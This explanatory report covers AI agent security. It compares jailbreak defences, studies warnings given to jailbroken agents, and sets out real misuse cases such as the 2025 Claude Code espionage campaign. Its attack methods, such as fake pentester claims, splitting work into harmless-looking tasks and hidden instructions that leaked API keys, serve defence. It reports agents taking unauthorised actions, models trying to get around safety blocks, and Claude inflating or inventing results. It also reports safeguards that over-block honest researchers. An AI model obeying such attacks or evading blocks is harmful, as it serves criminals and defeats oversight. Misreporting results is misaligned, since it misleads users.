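### Sixteen defences on two small models

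Most published defences look good in their inventors' own tests. Mia and colleagues compared 16 of them under the same conditions, using two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, to write the agent's replies. They ran nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama, with 50 harmful requests for each. They also tested both models on plainly harmful requests and on XSTest's harmless requests, which can sound dangerous. The table shows seven of the defences.

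| Defence | Average success of nine jailbreaks (Llama) | Most successful jailbreak (Llama) | Harmless requests refused (Llama) | Harmless requests refused (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Prompt Guard: screens the input | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase: rewords the request | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% | 18.8% |
| JBShield: adjusts internal activity | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% | 39.6% |
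| SafeProbing: checks for danger while the model writes | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Self-Reminder: repeats the safety instructions | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Self-Eval: has a model evaluate safety | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| ICD: shows examples of refusals | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% | 7.6% |

In the researchers' setup, Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak by blocking everything. SafeProbing offered the best balance on Llama, but it roughly doubled the response time on Qwen. Self-Reminder worked much better on Qwen than on Llama.

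An average across jailbreaks can hide a serious weakness to one of them. ICD stopped three of the nine jailbreaks completely but let another through in 66% of attempts. An attacker who can try several jailbreaks will soon find that one.

Some defences made a model less safe. Aligner, which uses a second model to revise unsafe replies, cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama from 34.0% to 4.2%, but raised the share of harmful replies to plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak from 2.5% to 23.8%. PARDEN, which has the model repeat its own answer as a test, left this share unchanged in Llama and raised it from 3.7% to 44.3% in Qwen. Defences varied just as widely in how much they slowed responses. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, increased Qwen's response time from 72 seconds to 825.

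The researchers then tested four of the defences on a Llama agent with tools and memory. Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies to zero under all three attacks, but 94% of the agent's plans were unsafe under TRACE, which attacks planning, and 96% of its memory was unsafe after MINJA, which plants false memories. Under TRACE, the judge rated 79% of the agent's tool interactions unsafe, slightly more than with no attack or defence. Self-Eval also increased the time per task from 122 seconds to 503.

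Larger and newer models may respond differently, but the sharp differences between these two are a good reason for an operator to test a defence with its own model and tools.

### Warning an agent that is already jailbroken

If a monitor detects trouble partway through a conversation, the program can warn the agent and let it continue, or it can end the session. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with eight open-weight models and 192 tasks in 42 fields. Each task had a risky version, in which the agent could take an unauthorised action alongside its legitimate work, and a harmless version, in which the matching action was authorised. In one risky task, the agent had to settle an account and could also make a transfer that nobody had approved.

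The researchers stopped each agent shortly before it acted, saved its state, and ran two copies from that point. One copy received a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other received a warning that also told it to consider safety and permissions.

| Model | Completed the risky task properly only with the warning | Took the unauthorised action with or without the warning | Completed the harmless task only without the warning |
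|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6% | 28.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.3% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.1% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.1% |

The warning was almost useless with Qwen3-14B, and it caused Mistral-Small-24B to fail 13.1% of the harmless tasks. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored the warning far less often than Qwen3-14B.

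A low figure in the middle column doesn't prove that a warning works, because the model might not have taken the unauthorised action even without the warning. The figures also combine runs where the jailbreak stayed in the conversation with an equal number where the researchers replaced it with harmless text and kept the rest of the history. The table therefore shows how unpredictable warnings are, but not how much the jailbreak contributed to the unauthorised actions.

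Wang and colleagues tried to predict each outcome from the models' internal activity. Their best results for a single model were between 0.68 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator can't rely on predictions this weak to decide which agents are safe to correct.

Ending the session is usually safer for a shop than adding a warning. A warning leaves everything the attacker wrote in the conversation, and the outcome then depends on the model. If the program ends the session and cancels any waiting tool calls, the next action doesn't happen, whatever the model would have decided. A new session should start without the old conversation or any notes the agent saved from it, but the program can carry over facts from the shop's own records, such as refunds already paid. Wang and colleagues didn't test ending the session, so this recommendation is based on how agents work.

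A false alarm makes an honest customer lose her place and explain herself again, so the program should pass her to a member of staff. If a dishonest customer opens a new chat, the shop's limits still apply to the account.

Correction makes more sense when the user owns what is at risk and a restart would waste hours of work, as with a long coding task. Newer models may also take correction better. OpenAI tested how its models react after a safety reviewer blocks an action during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary restriction, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Neither test included a user urging the model on.

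### Whether the model can be a security boundary

People who build agents disagree about how much these defenses help. Some security specialists hold that a model can never be a security boundary, meaning a barrier that holds whatever the attacker does. David C argues that training can make an attack harder but can't create a firm boundary, and an attacker can keep trying. By contrast, the order system that checks a customer number returns the same result on the thousandth attempt as on the first. Providers largely concede that they can't guarantee a model will resist every attack. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

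Others answer that permissions don't separate good uses of a permitted tool from bad ones. The shop has to let its agent refund broken cups, and an honest claim and a false one produce the same tool call. Security work has the same problem with higher stakes. Breaking into a server may be a crime or a test that its owner ordered, and Anthropic says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Agarwal and colleagues add that filters outside the model tend to react late and miss harm that builds over many steps. They want the model itself to learn when to stop. OpenAI likewise calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an extra layer.

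As security specialists rightly argue, ordinary code that checks a register of approved tests would handle the break-in example better than a model that has only the user's word. A similar check would work for the missing parcel but not for the broken cup, where a person or a model has to judge the story.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different losses. Suppose dishonest customers make 1,000 false claims of €20 in a month. If the model pays 30% of them, the shop loses €6,000, and if a better model pays 10%, it loses €2,000. No limit on the model's permissions could have saved that €4,000 without also turning away honest customers. But even with the better model, the shop could lose the full €20,000 if someone finds and shares a jailbreak that works every time, and only a cap on refunds lowers that worst case.

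An operator can therefore decide how much authority to give the agent by estimating what the business would lose if the model obeyed every attacker. If the business could survive that loss, it is worth paying to lower the attack success rate. But even a success rate of 0.1% doesn't justify access that could bankrupt the business. The risk with a strong model is that the operator sees good test results and is tempted to raise the refund cap to €500 again.

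## When the attacker supplies the tools

The shop's limits on its agent work because the shop wants to keep them. A thief who runs a coding agent on their own computer is the operator, and can remove any such limit. This thief wants to use the model's skills, so all they need from the provider is a capable model that doesn't refuse.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who worked this way, running Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing. The criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the criminal had switched off the agent's requests for confirmation and had claimed to be an authorised security tester in a file of instructions that the agent used in every session.

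### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger operation, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

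The attackers chose each target and built a program that divided the work among several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried the passwords they found and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The tools were mostly standard security programs that anyone can download.

The attackers approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take, so these approvals did not protect the victims. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

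Claude's safety training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine. Claude did not have the whole plan or any record of who had authorised the supposed tests.

The attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, told the affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

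### How far to trust the account

Some outside security researchers questioned the report when it came out, partly because it included no technical traces they could check, such as the attackers' internet addresses. Anthropic included such traces for many of the cases it published in September 2026, but readers still have to rely largely on the company's word for the 2025 account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the 2025 report recommends using AI for defence.

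The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work. Part of its evidence is the speed of the requests. Its public summary originally said that the agent made thousands of requests per second, but a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. That is still too fast for someone typing, but an ordinary script can match it, so speed alone doesn't prove that the model was making the decisions.

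The figure also measures effort rather than success. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

The general claim that an agent can do most of the routine work of a break-in has become more believable since then. Anthropic has found criminals, activists and other state groups working the same way, and free programs now provide many of the tools the 2025 attackers built themselves. But nobody outside Anthropic has had the logs to confirm how much Claude did in this campaign.

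### Refusals that attackers got around

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse, but two of them show how an attacker gets past a refusal.

In the first case, someone in Iran used free accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The attacker then broke the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions, where Claude refused less consistently. The results included a program that could log keystrokes and take screenshots. Anthropic saw the attacker build and test these tools, but not use them in live attacks.

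The second case involved users linked to Chinese police and state security offices. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for suppressing dissent, but after the user reworded the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related operation, Claude helped over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. These users relied on Claude for analysis and needed no hacking tools.

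In both cases the attacker lost almost nothing by being refused. A refusal is more useful if the provider counts it against the account, just as the shop can treat a blocked refund as a sign of fraud. A request for a harmless-looking web page deserves more suspicion if the same user has already asked for spying software nine times.

All but one of the cases in the report involved only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy the abilities of a model, and it is the only case in which the stronger Fable and Mythos models appear. This is encouraging, but people had little time to misuse Fable. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, suspended access within days because of the export controls, and restored access around 1 July, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The public could use it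 for only about two of the nine months. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

### What the banned accounts were doing

We can learn little about the average attacker from a few striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

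| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and few had the model move through a network as the 2025 spies did. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code.

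Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the score. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. The program that linked the steps together set the group apart. It ran on the attackers' side, where Anthropic could not remove it.

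The sample is biased because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to match to the catalogue. It also leaves out people who use other companies' models. A request to write malware is fairly easy to recognise, whereas an attacker moving through a network may look like an administrator doing routine maintenance, so the true share of live intrusions could be higher than 6.5%.

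### Who gets the strongest models

A provider can't take away an attacker's own tools, but it can decide which model the attacker gets. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

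The arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards, because a jailbreak that defeats them turns Fable into something close to Mythos. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use them on a large scale.

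There is some evidence that this pushes attackers towards weaker models. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities into their own model. Anthropic reports that they gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In another case, a scientist was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers confined the scientist to two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

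However, weaker models can still do a lot of damage. All the break-ins in the September report used models below the Fable class, and one break-in exposed more than 300,000 national identity records. Restricting the newest model limits the new abilities attackers gain, but they can still do this kind of damage with weaker models.

Tiered access also makes the top tier worth breaking into. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

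### Checking, watching and banning users

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve. It bans those who fail. Identity checks make each new account more expensive, but professional criminals have experience with them. The group that attacked the AI companies also had an automated system that opened accounts on trading and shopping sites and got through their identity checks.

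A provider could go further and run the agent's tools on its own servers, where it would see every command and could block connections to strangers' computers. But a tool call is only text, and an attacker with ordinary access to the model can have their own program carry it out, as the 2025 spies did. Hosted execution therefore restrains attackers only if the provider stops offering the model in any other way. That would be a serious loss for programmers, who want an agent to work on files on their own machines. Hosted execution would also miss abuse that needs no outside connection. For example, one contractor used Claude's hosted environment to produce briefings on dissidents for what were probably Chinese government clients.

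Monitoring across sessions deals more directly with attacks split into harmless-looking steps. In Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment, the agents forgot each step before they saw the next, but a provider can keep the whole record. Since June 2026, Anthropic has stored all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. The rule covers business customers too, so a company that wants nothing stored has to use a weaker model or another provider. Anthropic says it logs each time an employee views this data and does not train models on it.

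Attackers have good reason to avoid such records. A platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used a service with no data retention, which hid what its customers were asking. Others spread their work over many accounts, which the provider then also has to link. Anthropic linked 29 accounts to one person in Bangladesh who was producing fake political news.

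Once the provider finds an operation, it can ban the accounts, which works best early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform for the Persian Gulf region. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that the later stages had reached real targets. But banned operators can return. After Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days and later used subscriptions under new identities.

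### What honest security researchers pay

Fable's safeguards cover offensive security work broadly, so they hinder people who test a company's defences as well as those who attack them.

At launch, these safeguards and the ones for other subjects affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This average understates the effect on security researchers, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. A security tester may trigger a classifier many times a day and get answers from a weaker model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

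The verification programmes let defenders get past the blocks, but they take time and suit organisations better than individuals. Students and independent researchers also find important flaws, but those with no employer to vouch for them will probably have more trouble qualifying. Attackers can use a stolen account or a model with fewer restrictions, so checks that are too strict may delay defenders more than criminals.

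Verification also can't guarantee good intentions. One member of an extortion group had broken into and blackmailed several companies, and claimed that two of them had also paid him or her legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. A reviewer who saw only the rewards would have taken this person for a successful researcher. Verified accounts therefore need monitoring too.

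Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's classifiers allowed two research projects on venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot reliably tell what a user intends, and that the provider needs to know who the user is and which institution backs them. That is reasonable, though it gives a few companies a lot of say over who can do advanced research.

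### Stolen accounts and other companies' models

Identity checks do little against an attacker who uses someone else's account. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, which are passwords that let programs use a provider's models. The keys' owners had accidentally left them in published software, and the activist switched between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the activist's list lost control of at least one internal system.

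For an ordinary operator, the most practical lesson in Anthropic's report is to protect its API key. If the shop leaves its key in its mobile app, a thief can run attacks at the shop's expense and under its name. The provider may then suspend the key, which would stop the shop's support agent from working. The shop should keep the key on its own server, set a spending limit and watch for use it can't explain.

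Attackers can also divide their work among several providers. The virology platform sent another company's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Its developer wrote an automatic test that failed if one of those prompts reached Claude. A fraudulent dating business used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look innocent.

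Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to its service led Anthropic to a Kenyan network of fake political posts. But one company has to notice the problem first, and sharing can't help when the attacker runs the other model on their own computer.

### Models that no provider can switch off

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without an account, so no company can see their prompts or cut off their access. They can also train the safety behaviour out of it.

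A case from Mali comes close to illustrating this. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs a local model on the service's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped Claude's help with the design, but it acknowledges that the ban doesn't affect the system already in use.

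A hosted model did the difficult engineering there, so access to strong models still mattered. In Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, the small model without safety training refused none of the tasks but completed none either. As long as the best downloadable models are less capable than the best hosted ones, a provider that denies access hinders the attacker.

That advantage shrinks as downloadable models improve, and some of the improvement may come from training them on hosted models' answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models, collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude without permission between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic's research, a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges barely touch on them, while Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes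 with Alibaba and has an interest in stressing the danger, but anyone planning a defence should assume that today's restricted abilities will eventually be available without restrictions.

### What the victim still controls

The victim's access controls work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. A server that rejects a stolen password rejects it whether it comes from a person, Claude or a self-hosted model. Anthropic found that the attacks in its September report relied mainly on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched systems, which the agents made faster and cheaper.

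Controls that limit permissions should hold up better than ones that try to recognise an attacker's software. A Russian-speaking espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Rewriting the malware doesn't help if the account it runs under has no right to open the files.

Least privilege also limits the damage from a single mistake. In one break-in, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If that credential had opened only one project, they would have needed another weakness to get further, which would have slowed the attack and given the company more chances to notice it. Because an attack can move this quickly, the system should suspend suspicious accounts automatically.

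Updating software is necessary but not enough. The French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on at least four sites. No update could have prevented this. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring them would have let the attack back in. A website's account shouldn't be able to change the site's backups.

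Changing the stolen passwords may not get an intruder out either. The extortion group created new keys and accounts inside its victims' systems so it could return after they replaced the old ones. The victim therefore has to look for everything the intruder created as well as what it stole.

Companies that run agents also have to protect the credentials those agents hold. The criminals who wanted an unreleased Claude model hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system gave them its live API keys for several providers. The attackers had their own agent, but they got these keys by exploiting the testing system's access. They could not have obtained live keys this way if the system had not held any.
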